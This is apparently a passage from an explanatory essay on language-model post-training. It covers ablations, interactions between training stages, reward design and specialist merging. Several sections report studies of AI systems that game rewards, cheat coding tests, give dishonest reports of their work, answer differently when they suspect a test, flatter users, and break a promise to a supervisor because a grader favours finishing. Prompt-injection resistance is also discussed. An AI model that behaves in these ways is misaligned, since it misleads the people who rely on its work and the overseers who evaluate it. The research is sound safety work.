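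To try to preserve the model's reasoning ability while adding the direct mode, the team had the model write new solutions to the earlier reasoning problems and mixed a selection of them into the SFT data. The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's scores in reasoning mode. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the last two tests are the team's own.

| Test | After reasoning RL | After adding the direct mode | After general RL |
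|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| Questions with a false premise | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| Tool use | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |

The team averaged 64 answers to each AIME question. If its scores are about as noisy as Olmo 3's, the total drop of 2.4 points is too large to be sampling noise, though the half point lost in the final stage could be. The total drop is less than one question in a 30-question competition. In exchange, the model gained 12 points on IFEval and 22 on tool use, and the team could deploy one model instead of two, which was cheaper and simpler.

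Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the specialized skill, and they say they accepted this for versatility. Few developers publish stage-by-stage results that show a decline and admit they chose to accept it. Yang and colleagues didn't test their explanation, though, for example by rerunning the last two stages with more hard mathematics in the mix to see whether the decline disappeared.

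Later releases separated the two modes. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares the original models with newer ones, labelled 2507, that come in separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the AIME 2025 score rose from 70.9 to 85.0 with reasoning (the Thinking version) and from 21.6 to 61.3 without it (the Instruct version). These gains are far larger than the loss the team had measured, so better training probably accounts for most of them, and they aren't evidence that combining the modes had been a mistake. But the team gave up the convenience of a single model, and Qwen3-VL also comes in separate versions.

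### Training data that may help a model recognize tests

Anthropic dropped some training data because it suspected the data made its models better at noticing when they were being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test can earn a good safety score and still behave badly in use. During safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned that it might be being tested, and it did so more as training went on. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model's behaviour became moderately worse.

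Anthropic removed whole categories of data and training environments for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2025). Opus 4.5 never trained on prompts resembling "honeypots", staged situations that offer the model a chance to do something seriously wrong. Anthropic also added no training to discourage the model from mentioning tests. Such training might only have taught it to keep quiet about them.

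The removal seemed to work at first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 26.5 per cent of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3 per cent with it. For an early snapshot of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 per cent. But Opus 4.5's share rose again during the rest of training and ended close to Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic thinks this happened partly because other training taught the model to consider why a user might be asking something.

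Suppressing Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested made its behaviour only slightly worse, and suppressing random internal features sometimes had a similar effect. On that evidence, this awareness influenced Opus 4.5's behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's, even though both models mentioned tests about equally often. Anthropic describes the removal as partly effective. It doesn't report that the discarded data had raised any safety score, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic gave up by removing it. The later card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more talk of being tested than in earlier models, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

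According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi's review of that model's system card, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on business techniques and on dealing with adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to trick it. Anthropic found that this training made the model less honest, and in 2026 left it out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was about five times less likely to give dishonest reports on its coding work, but it was less resistant to prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file so that a model reading it will obey them. In one comparison the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.07 to 0.26 per cent, and the results for controlling a computer were much worse.

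The blogger strongly suspects that the missing training caused the weaker resistance. This is plausible, since practice against deceptive agents should help a model recognize tricks. But Opus 4.8 also mistook fewer harmless texts for attacks, so it may have become less suspicious in general. Neither explanation accounts for the web browsing results, which didn't show the same decline. An ablation that restored only the training on adversarial agents could show which explanation is right, and might also show whether the business training alone had caused the dishonesty.

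### Coding environments that reward cheating

Coding environments usually reward a model when its program passes tests. The model can pass them without solving the problem if its program recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. Exploiting a flaw in the reward this way is called reward hacking, and it raises the training score just as a real solution would.

Anthropic measures how often its models cheat, using difficult coding problems on which earlier models often cheated and impossible problems on which the only honest response is to give up. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which a classifier detected cheating.

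| Model | Difficult problems | Impossible problems | Impossible problems, with an instruction not to cheat | Sample of training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 14 | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 53 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 30 | 23 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 55 | 35 | 1 |

Cheating on the difficult problems almost disappeared between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, and results from extra tests hidden from the model matched the classifier's. But Opus 4.5 still cheated on more than half of the impossible problems, and on a third of them when explicitly told to report a problem it couldn't solve. A company that tested only on solvable problems would have concluded that it had fixed the cheating.

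Since Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic has changed the prompts in many of its coding environments, including those most open to cheating. The new prompts tell the model that taking the shortcut the reward allows is acceptable in that environment, a method called inoculation prompting. A model that cheats after such a prompt isn't disobeying anyone, so it should be less likely to learn disobedience as a general habit. The prompts don't fix the flaw in the reward, and some cheating continues. Anthropic also changed its training data, RL environments and rewards after the Claude 4 models to improve safety, and it credits these and other changes with better behaviour since Opus 4.5. The published cheating rates don't show how much any one change contributed.

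A reward that checks answers perfectly can still reinforce bad habits. In about 1 per cent of Opus 4.5's training on science and mathematics questions, the model reasoned its way to one answer and then submitted another. Anthropic thinks the model probably recognized the question and recalled the answer. These responses scored as correct, so training strengthened a habit of giving reasons unrelated to the conclusion.

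### Models that follow the grader

RL can also change what a model aims at while its scores stay the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, such a model gives the same answers as one that follows the developers. So the researchers, who work at OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research, created a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want.

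1. They made two copies of the same checkpoint.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did. A large difference in the direction of the grader's supposed preference indicates reward-seeking.

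The grader's preference could have been stated in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may treat it as a test. In one such case, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and followed the user instead.

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. An early checkpoint broke the promise in 40 per cent of trials when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so chance could account for only a few points of that growth.

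The team also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users or developers, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set users against developers, the results changed little during training, so the models had become more sensitive to the grader, not just more willing to believe documents.

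These were unreleased checkpoints, so the results don't show how the public version of o3 behaves. The invented documents may also have affected the models in unintended ways. Both copies of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than the checkpoint did before the extra training, perhaps because the documents kept mentioning honesty. Comparing the two copies partly corrects for this, since both were trained on documents that mentioned honesty.

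An experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, links reward-seeking to the coding environments. The grader's supposed preference shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for a version trained to cheat on tests. So a team that tolerates a flawed coding reward may get a model that cheats at coding and also pays more attention to graders in general.

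No single reward causes a model to guess what the grader wants, which makes this behaviour hard to leave out. Because guessing works in almost every environment, Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to encourage it. They also doubt that more varied environments would remove it, because a model that guesses correctly earns full reward in those too.

### Dropping, capping, shortening or repairing a reward

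Dropping a reward makes the most sense when another signal covers the same skill. DeepSeek did not need a reward model in mathematics because a program checked the answers. It would have needed another source for much of its gain in chat quality if it had gone without a reward model for general requests. Opus 4.8's weaker resistance to prompt injection may be an example of what a team loses when it drops training that did some good.

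Reducing a reward's weight can have less effect than expected, at least when the algorithm rescales rewards by each group's average and standard deviation, as DeepSeek's does. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the language reward adds at most 1 more. In a group where half the answers are correct, having 5 per cent of the reasoning in the wrong language lowers an answer's final score by only about 0.1. But if all the answers are correct and half of them have this flaw, the flawed ones get −1 and the others +1, a difference of 2 points. Cutting the language reward to a tenth of its weight would leave that difference unchanged, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

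A ceiling on the language reward works better here. If every answer with at least 95 per cent of its words in the target language earns the full reward, correct answers that meet this threshold tie, and training stops pushing for a higher percentage. The model can then quote a foreign phrase without penalty. A ceiling suits qualities that people need only enough of, such as readability, and is less useful for qualities like correctness, where more is always better.

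Training on a reward for less time works if the benefit arrives before the harm, as in the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. To know when to stop, a team needs a separate measure that reveals the harm. DeepSeek had Codeforces, which can reveal damage to programming but wouldn't detect increasing flattery, the likelier fault when rewards are based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The right stopping point may also differ between reward models.

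Repairing the grader keeps the useful part of the signal, and it is the natural choice when the flaw is specific, such as tests that the model can see. But a partial repair may leave the model with an incentive to cheat on the hardest problems. Suppose hidden tests catch 90 per cent of cheating programs, so cheating earns the reward 10 per cent of the time. Honesty earns more than that on a problem the model can honestly solve 60 per cent of the time, but only half as much on one it can solve 5 per cent of the time. On an impossible problem, honesty earns nothing unless the grader rewards the model for saying that the problem can't be solved. This could be one reason why Opus 4.5 stopped cheating on difficult problems but not on impossible ones.

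A penalty for detected cheating would reverse the incentive to cheat. If the grader catches 90% of cheats and subtracts a point for each, cheating earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points on average, which is worse than failing honestly. But the penalty applies only when the grader detects a cheat, so it also encourages cheating that the grader can't detect.

Reward-seeking makes any repair harder to judge. A model that has learned to follow the grader may stop cheating where it expects hidden tests and continue where it expects a weaker check, and its scores in the repaired environment would look the same as those of a model that had stopped cheating everywhere. A team could use Højmark and colleagues' method to tell the two apart. It would train one checkpoint with the old grader and another with the repaired one, give copies of each the invented documents, and test whether the repair made the model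 less responsive to what it believes the grader rewards.

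## How changes and training stages affect one another

The effect of a repaired reward or a shorter training stage depends on the rest of the training recipe. The length limit in Olmo 3 Instruct lowered mathematics scores before RL but led to better results after it. In OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, changes that had each looked beneficial made the model worse when combined. A team that tests each change separately will miss effects like these.

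### Measuring an interaction

An interaction is the amount by which two changes together differ from the sum of their separate effects. To measure it for changes A and B, a team trains four models and calculates

interaction = score with both − score with A alone − score with B alone + score with neither.

Suppose a baseline scores 50, new coding data raises it to 53 and a new reward raises it to 52. If the changes don't affect each other, the model with both should score 55. If it scores 51 instead, the interaction is 51 − 55 = −4, and the team would have done better to adopt only one of them.

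This is also why add-one and leave-one-out ablations can disagree. In the example, adding the reward to the baseline raises the score by 2 points, but removing it from the full recipe also raises the score by 2 points, from 51 to 53. The interaction is the difference between the reward's effects in the two settings, +2 and −2. The precision fix that Khatri and colleagues tested shows the same pattern with more parts involved. It helped the baseline a great deal but the full recipe hardly at all.

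If each of *k* changes can be present or absent, there are 2*ᵏ* combinations to test, which is 8 for three changes, 256 for eight and more than a million for twenty. With a fractional factorial design, a team tests only a carefully chosen subset and assumes that some interactions are too small to matter.

To test three changes, a team could train four models instead of eight: one with A alone, one with B alone, one with C alone and one with all three. It would then estimate the effect of C by comparing the average score of the two models that have C with the average of the two that don't. Suppose the baseline score is 50, A and B together add 4 points, and the changes have no other effect. The first three models score 50 and the fourth scores 54, so the models with C average 52 and the others average 50. The team would wrongly attribute the 2-point difference to C, because this design can't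 separate the effect of C from the interaction between A and B.

With eight changes, a standard 16-run design separates each change's own effect from the interactions between pairs, as long as no three changes interact. But the design gives only seven estimates for the 28 pairwise interactions, so each estimate combines four of them. If one is large, the team needs further runs to find the pair responsible. The 16 runs take a sixteenth of the compute needed to test all 256 combinations. Each estimate also compares the average of eight runs with the average of the other eight, so it has only about a third of the noise of a comparison between two single runs.

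### Preference tuning and RL in Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues published the four scores needed to measure one interaction between whole stages. They ran RL for 1,000 steps on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the checkpoint after preference tuning with DPO. The table shows the average over ten tests and the individual scores for six of them. BigBench-Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks. The last column gives the standard deviation that test noise alone would produce in the interaction, which is twice that of a single run.

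| Test | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + RL | All three | Interaction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 42.7 | 50.2 | +4.7 | 3.0 |
| BigBench-Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 | +4.0 | 0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 70.7 | 73.4 | −4.6 | 0.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 | −2.9 | 1.1 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 | +1.5 | 1.8 |
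| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.4 | 77.9 | +0.6 | 0.4 |

On average, the effects of DPO and RL add up, but on some individual tests the effect of RL depends on which stage came before it. On GPQA, RL lowered the score by 3.1 points when it followed SFT directly and raised it by 1.6 when it followed DPO. A team that had tested RL only on the SFT checkpoint would have concluded that RL harms scientific knowledge. On LiveCodeBench, RL raised the score by 2.9 points after SFT and lowered it by 1.7 after DPO.

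The GPQA result is more striking but less well supported. The scores come from single runs, and the interaction of 4.7 points is only about 1.6 times the noise, which chance would produce in roughly one test in nine. The released 7-billion-parameter model, which went through the same three stages, averaged 46.2 on GPQA over three runs. Replacing the 50.2 in the table with that figure shrinks the interaction to 0.7. Using the released model's scores in the same way leaves interactions of +3.8 on BigBench-Hard and −2.8 on LiveCodeBench. This is a rough check, because the released model probably came from a different RL run. Reducing the noise in the GPQA interaction to half a point would take about 35 test runs on each of the four models, and would not remove the chance variation that comes from relying on a single training run.

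The two RL runs also used different problems. Before each run, the team removed problems that the starting checkpoint solved in more than five of eight attempts, and the DPO checkpoint could solve more of them. This probably didn't matter much, because the SFT checkpoint did about equally well with either set.

Ettinger and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the SFT or the DPO checkpoint was the better start for RL, and the answer varied with the test. RL did little to raise AlpacaEval scores, so the DPO checkpoint kept its lead there. On Omega, a mathematics test close to the RL data, both starting points reached about the same score. On the 2025 AIME, DPO had left little room for further improvement, so RL from the SFT checkpoint almost caught up, scoring 62.4 against 64.2 from the DPO checkpoint. Negative interactions are normal in such cases because both stages correct some of the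 same mistakes, which leaves fewer for the second stage to correct. Over the ten tests, the DPO checkpoint's advantage shrank only from 2.6 points to 2.2 after RL, so the team kept the DPO stage.

The same data can also lower scores with one training method and raise them with another. The preferred answers in Olmo 3 Think's preference data came from Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. When the team trained an SFT checkpoint to imitate the preferred answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, and it did worse on every test. When the team instead used DPO to contrast those answers with the rejected ones, the average rose to 72.9. The team thinks the preferred answers were weaker than the examples the model had already imitated, but that the model could still learn from how they differed from the rejected ones.

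If the team had run an ablation that used these answers only for SFT, it would have discarded a useful dataset. A dataset's label also doesn't always predict which scores the data will raise. In preference tuning for Olmo 3 Instruct, adding more code prompts lowered code scores.

### When the best SFT score leads to a worse model

At many companies, one group handles SFT and another handles RL. The SFT group usually passes on the checkpoint with the best scores, assuming that higher scores after SFT lead to higher scores after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested that assumption in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. They varied the SFT examples and the number of passes over them, then measured each checkpoint's accuracy on seven mathematics tests before and after RL.

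Kang and colleagues found that the best checkpoint after SFT was often not the best after RL. Eight passes over the same examples gave higher SFT scores than two and took four times the compute, but the models were visibly worse after RL. Training a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model on the shortest solutions raised its SFT score faster than training on randomly chosen ones, but its score after RL was lower. They think the short solutions were close to what the model already wrote, so they were easy to learn but taught it less about reasoning. Repeated SFT initially made Qwen3 4B much better than the base model, but after RL it was worse than a base model trained with RL alone.

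Some repetition still helped. With the same SFT budget, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Extra passes therefore raise scores up to a point, beyond which a team may need to leave them out, but the team can't find that point from SFT scores alone.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained with various amounts of data and numbers of passes, the SFT score explained 43 per cent of the variation in results after RL. Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors and found two. One is the model's loss on held-out examples from the SFT dataset, which rises sharply when the model has overfitted. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers to a problem is correct. If a model writes *n* answers and *c* are correct, the estimate for *k* tries is

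Pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

If a model solves a problem in only 4 of 256 tries, its ordinary score on that problem is 1.6 per cent, but its Pass@64 is 69 per cent. Pass@64 matters for RL because RL strengthens correct answers that the model already writes occasionally, and the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong. For example, a checkpoint that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an ordinary score of 50 per cent and a Pass@64 of 50 per cent. A second checkpoint that solves every problem 40 per cent of the time has a lower ordinary score, 40 per cent, but a Pass@64 of almost 100 per cent. RL has far more room to improve the second checkpoint, because it already solves every problem some of the time.

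The table shows how well each measure ranked the checkpoints by their results after RL, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Model | What varied in SFT | Ordinary SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Amount of data and passes | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Amount of data and passes | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | Choice of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
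| Mistral NeMo 12B | Choice of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no entry for held-out loss because each dataset has its own held-out examples, which makes the losses impossible to compare. The ordinary score is still informative at around 0.7, but a team that chose by it alone would regularly start an RL run of up to five days from the wrong checkpoint. Estimating pass@64 takes much less compute than such a run, although Kang and colleagues generated 256 answers to every question to do it.

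The study covers only mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Conversations have no equivalent of "at least one correct answer", so a chat team would need another predictor. Kang and colleagues also ran RL at least four times for each SFT setup and reported the best result, so their scores are what a checkpoint can reach with some luck, and a single run will usually score lower.

Olmo 3 offers some independent support. Its DPO checkpoint was a better starting point for RL than its SFT checkpoint, even though the DPO checkpoint wrote less varied answers. The DPO checkpoint also solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 tries.

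### Mixing RL tasks

RL on one kind of task can make a model worse at another, and mixing the tasks can prevent this. In the Olmo team's experiment with RL on precise instructions, mixing in other tasks kept the chat score from falling, and the IFEval score still rose by about as much as it did without them. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the steady chat score to the LLM judge that scored the chat answers, which discouraged the model from meeting a word limit with an answer that read badly.

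In each of three domains (general chat, instruction following and mathematics), the mixed run also earned less reward during training than a model trained on that domain alone, but the single-domain model's test scores were no better. The team suggests that part of the extra reward came from over-optimization. Another possible reason for the gap is that the mixed model's training was split across four domains, so it had less training in each. That would make its test scores more impressive, since it still matched the specialized models.

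A team that compared these runs by training reward would have rejected mixing. The results support mixing for the tested skills but don't show what else the models learned from it.

### How unrewarded traits spread

RL can make a trait more common even if no reward mentions it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. The average of *s* over the model's answers then changes by

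Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*).

This follows from the definitions. The new average of *s* is the old average of ω × *s*, and the average of ω is 1, so subtracting the old average of *s* leaves the covariance of ω and *s*. The trait spreads if the answers that training makes more likely tend to show it, whatever the reason.

Training that rewards only correctness can also make a model more inclined to agree with users. In an invented example, a model answers questions that come with a hint from the user, and half its answers are correct. It follows the hint in 60 per cent of its correct answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones, or 40 per cent overall. A training step then multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8, so 60 per cent of its answers are correct. Hint-following rises to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per cent.

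Soubki and colleagues ran this experiment on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with hints that were correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run, and rewarded only correct answers. To measure undue agreement, they swapped one wrong hint for another and recorded how often the model's answer changed to match. The changes they calculated from the equation closely matched those they measured over 100 training steps.

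The match shows that a team can estimate the covariance reliably from a sample of answers. It doesn't show why the trait accompanied the reward, because the equation is true by definition. The calculation also needs the probabilities from after the training step, so it can explain a change but not forecast it. A team can still make a rough forecast before training by checking whether the high-reward answers in a batch are more flattering or longer than the low-reward ones.

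The equation also shows how one stage can introduce a problem that the next makes worse. Selection can't spread a trait that no answer shows. Suppose a base model never flatters the user, and SFT on some careless examples makes it do so in 2 per cent of answers. Those answers also tend to be correct, so RL makes them five times as common, raising the rate to 10 per cent. RL on the base model would have produced no flattery. The interaction is 10 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 8 points, so most of the flattery comes from the combination, and the team could remove those 8 points by fixing either stage.

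*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a related theoretical reason to worry about mixing. It proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and predicts that with the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If a team has enough compute to reinforce successful answers 1,000 times and trains in a single environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced all 1,000 times. If the team spreads the same training over ten environments, each local habit is reinforced about 100 times, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced 1,000 times.

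The essay *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

This is compatible with the Olmo results. Mixing can weaken tricks that exploit one grader while strengthening a model's general habit of paying attention to graders. IFEval and AlpacaEval would detect the first effect but not the second, because a model that correctly guesses what a grader rewards scores well on both benchmarks.

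The evidence on real models is divided. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking increased during RL in unreleased versions of o3. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3 using checkpoints from before and after RL, but found no increase. This was one person's course project, though the code and all the test outputs are public. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL for the habit to develop, or its four domains may have been too few. Neither study tested the prediction directly, because neither varied the number of environments while keeping compute fixed. A team could do so by training copies of one checkpoint on two, eight and 32 kinds of task for the same number of steps, then applying Højmark and colleagues' test to each.

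Until someone does this, the prediction is a poor reason to give up mixing, which has measured benefits. It does more to justify adding a test for reward-seeking to the suite.

### Training specialists separately and merging them

Some developers avoid mixing skills during RL by training a separate model for each skill and then combining the models, a method called specialist merging. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Microsoft AI's MAI-Thinking-1 all use it. Xiaomi's version is multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

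1. The team runs SFT once, so that all the specialists share a starting point.
2. It copies that checkpoint for each skill, such as mathematics, coding or using tools, and trains each copy with rewards and settings that suit the skill.
3. It chooses the best checkpoint of each specialist as a teacher.
4. A student model writes its own answers to prompts from every domain. The teacher for that domain calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
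5. Training makes a token more likely where the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely where the teacher gives it a lower one.

The signal for each token is log(teacher's probability / student's probability). If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is log 3, or about +1.1. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the signal is about −2.3. Ordinary RL usually gives one score to a whole answer, so a student with a good teacher gets much more detailed guidance. Because the student writes the answers itself, it also gets corrections for its own mistakes.

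Training a separate specialist model for each domain avoids several conflicts. A mathematics specialist can write tens of thousands of tokens per answer while a chat specialist learns to be brief. The team can stop training each specialist when its own held-out scores peak, whereas in a mixed run they have to stop training on every domain at once. A faulty coding grader can't damage the chat specialist, and the team can fix the grader without repeating the other runs.

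Other conflicts are only postponed until the merging step. If a user asks for a friendly explanation of a bug, the coding teacher and the chat teacher may favour very different answers, and someone has to decide which teacher grades the student's answer. The student also learns its teachers' faults, because it copies their probabilities for every token and can't separate skills from habits. A coding teacher that has learned to cheat on tests can pass that on along with its coding ability.

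If specialists don't affect one another, merging them lets a team run ablations with much less compute. Suppose a team has six specialists and three possible changes to each. Testing every combination of these 18 changes on the full mix would take 262,144 runs. If the team tests each specialist separately, it needs only eight runs per specialist, or 48 in total, and each is smaller than a run on the full mix.

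Those runs measure the specialist, but users get the merged student. If a new reward raises the coding specialist's score by 4 points and the student's by only 1, three quarters of the gain has been lost in merging. The change may also have altered the student's behaviour in conversation, which the coding team had no reason to test. A team therefore needs to repeat the merge with and without any change it seriously intends to keep, and test the student on everything. To find out which specialist an unwanted habit came from, it can also leave out one at a time and merge the rest, which takes little compute.

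### Running RL in stages

GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade instead train one model on different kinds of task in sequence. Nemotron-Cascade starts with human preferences, then moves to instruction following, mathematics, coding and finally software engineering. Each stage can have its own reward and settings, as a separate specialist model can, but the team doesn't have to merge any models.

The main risk is that a later stage erases skills the model learned in an earlier one. Nvidia reports that this rarely happened with Nemotron-Cascade, and that later stages sometimes improved earlier skills. By contrast, the last two stages of Qwen3's training lowered its scores in competition mathematics. We can't tell whether staging or merging is better by comparing the finished models, because they also differ in their base models, data and compute.

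Teams also have to choose the order of the stages, which the interaction formula leaves out. Running RL before preference tuning could give a different model from running it afterwards, and there are six possible orders for three stages and 120 for five. Nvidia found that training on human preferences first improved reasoning far more than expected from a stage meant for style. A team that left preference training until the end, as many recipes do, would have missed that benefit.

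Staging also means that early changes take more compute to test. In a five-stage sequence, testing a change to the last stage requires rerunning only that stage, while testing a change to the first requires rerunning all five, because every later stage starts from a different checkpoint. Judging an early change by scores taken straight after its own stage saves compute but is risky, because such scores misled the SFT groups in Kang and colleagues' experiments. A team without enough compute to rerun the whole sequence for every candidate can use Pass@64 to reduce the list to two or three, and run only those through to the end.

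## When a small gain does not justify a more complex recipe

Every stage and reward in a recipe makes experiments like these more expensive, so a change can raise scores, do no visible harm and still be a poor addition. The gain shows up immediately in a table of results, but the added expense builds up over months and often falls on people who had no part in the decision.

### What a new component costs

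Most components add settings to the recipe. Microsoft AI counts simplicity among its design principles, yet it lists more than twenty values for the RL runs behind MAI-Thinking-1, such as the weight of the length penalty and the age at which an answer becomes too old to train on. Some values also change on a schedule. The length penalty's weight stays at 0.25 until the limit on answer length reaches 128,000 tokens, then drops to zero. Testing every combination of three values for each of five settings would take 243 runs.

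A component may also need extra code to work. When MAI-Thinking-1 writes answers for training, it keeps out stray words by picking each token from the most likely candidates, which together hold 97 per cent of the probability. But when the training program still used tokens outside that group, runs could collapse within a few steps. Microsoft AI therefore stores the list of permitted tokens for every position and reuses it in training. A higher cut-off would have let the model explore more but required moving larger lists between machines, so the company chose 97 per cent.

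A more complex recipe makes faults harder to trace, because one component can hide a weakness in another. Microsoft AI uses a version of GRPO, a common RL algorithm that scores each answer by subtracting its group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of right answers. If 127 of 128 answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.088, and the wrong answer scores −0.992 / 0.088, or about −11. The recipe avoids such extreme scores with a filter that discards problems the model solves less than 10 or more than 80 per cent of the time, which keeps every score between −3 and 3. If an engineer later removed the filter, training might become unstable, and the engineer might wrongly blame newly added data.

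Teams also have to redo the work when the base model changes. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested popular RL techniques one at a time on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base and already post-trained versions, trained them on easy, medium and hard mathematics problems, and scored them on six mathematics tests.

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did not |
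|---|---|---|
| Letting unlikely tokens gain probability faster ("clip higher") | Post-trained models | Base models, where it could lower scores |
| Giving every token equal weight, instead of every answer | Base models | Post-trained models, which mostly did better with equal weight per answer |
| Ignoring answers that hit the length limit ("overlong filtering") | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit mostly vanished |

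The best setting for clip higher differed with model size. The 4-billion-parameter model did best at 0.32, the highest value tried, and the larger model did best at 0.28, the value most projects copy from the paper that introduced clip higher. Liu and colleagues also saw the instability described above when they divided by the standard deviation on easy problems, where rewards were nearly all the same. On hard problems, the division made little difference.

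### Gains that Microsoft AI passed up

Microsoft AI's clearest examples of rejecting an improvement come from pre-training. In one case, it decided not to use a somewhat better tokenizer that it had developed itself. Switching would have meant fitting the new tokenizer into the company's tools, and would probably also have made it harder to compare new models with those using the old tokenizer. The company judges base models by how well they predict each token of held-out text, and those figures are comparable only between models that split text in the same way. It doesn't say how much better the new tokenizer was, so outsiders can't judge whether the gain would have justified the switch.

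For other design choices, the company turns the gap measured on its scaling ladder into a number called efficiency gain. Researchers fit a curve to the baseline models,

*L* = *A* × *C*^(−α) + *E*,

where *L* is the prediction error, *C* is the cost of training, *E* is the error that no amount of training removes, and *A* and α set the height and steepness of the curve. They then use the curve to calculate

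efficiency gain = baseline's cost for the same error / candidate's cost.

MAI-Thinking-1's network alternates ordinary layers with layers divided into 512 small "experts", eight of which process each token. A more common design puts experts in every layer. Microsoft AI tested two versions of that design, and the better one had an efficiency gain of 1.03 measured by computation but 0.82 measured by time. If that version took 100 days to train, the alternating layout would need 3 per cent more computation to match it but would finish in 82 days, because the hardware ran the common design's computation at only about 80 per cent of the speed it reached with the alternating layout (0.82 / 1.03).

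Microsoft AI pays for time, but it usually compares designs by computation because time favours established designs, which engineers have often spent years speeding up. The company's software may simply have suited its own layout better. The 3 per cent margin is also small. If α were 0.1, it would correspond to a 0.3 per cent difference in the part of the error that training can remove.

The company chose 512 experts to balance quality against the cost of training and running the model, although 1,024 gave a larger efficiency gain. Compared with 256 experts, the gain was about 1.19 with 512 and about 1.35 with 1,024. The company left larger numbers for later.

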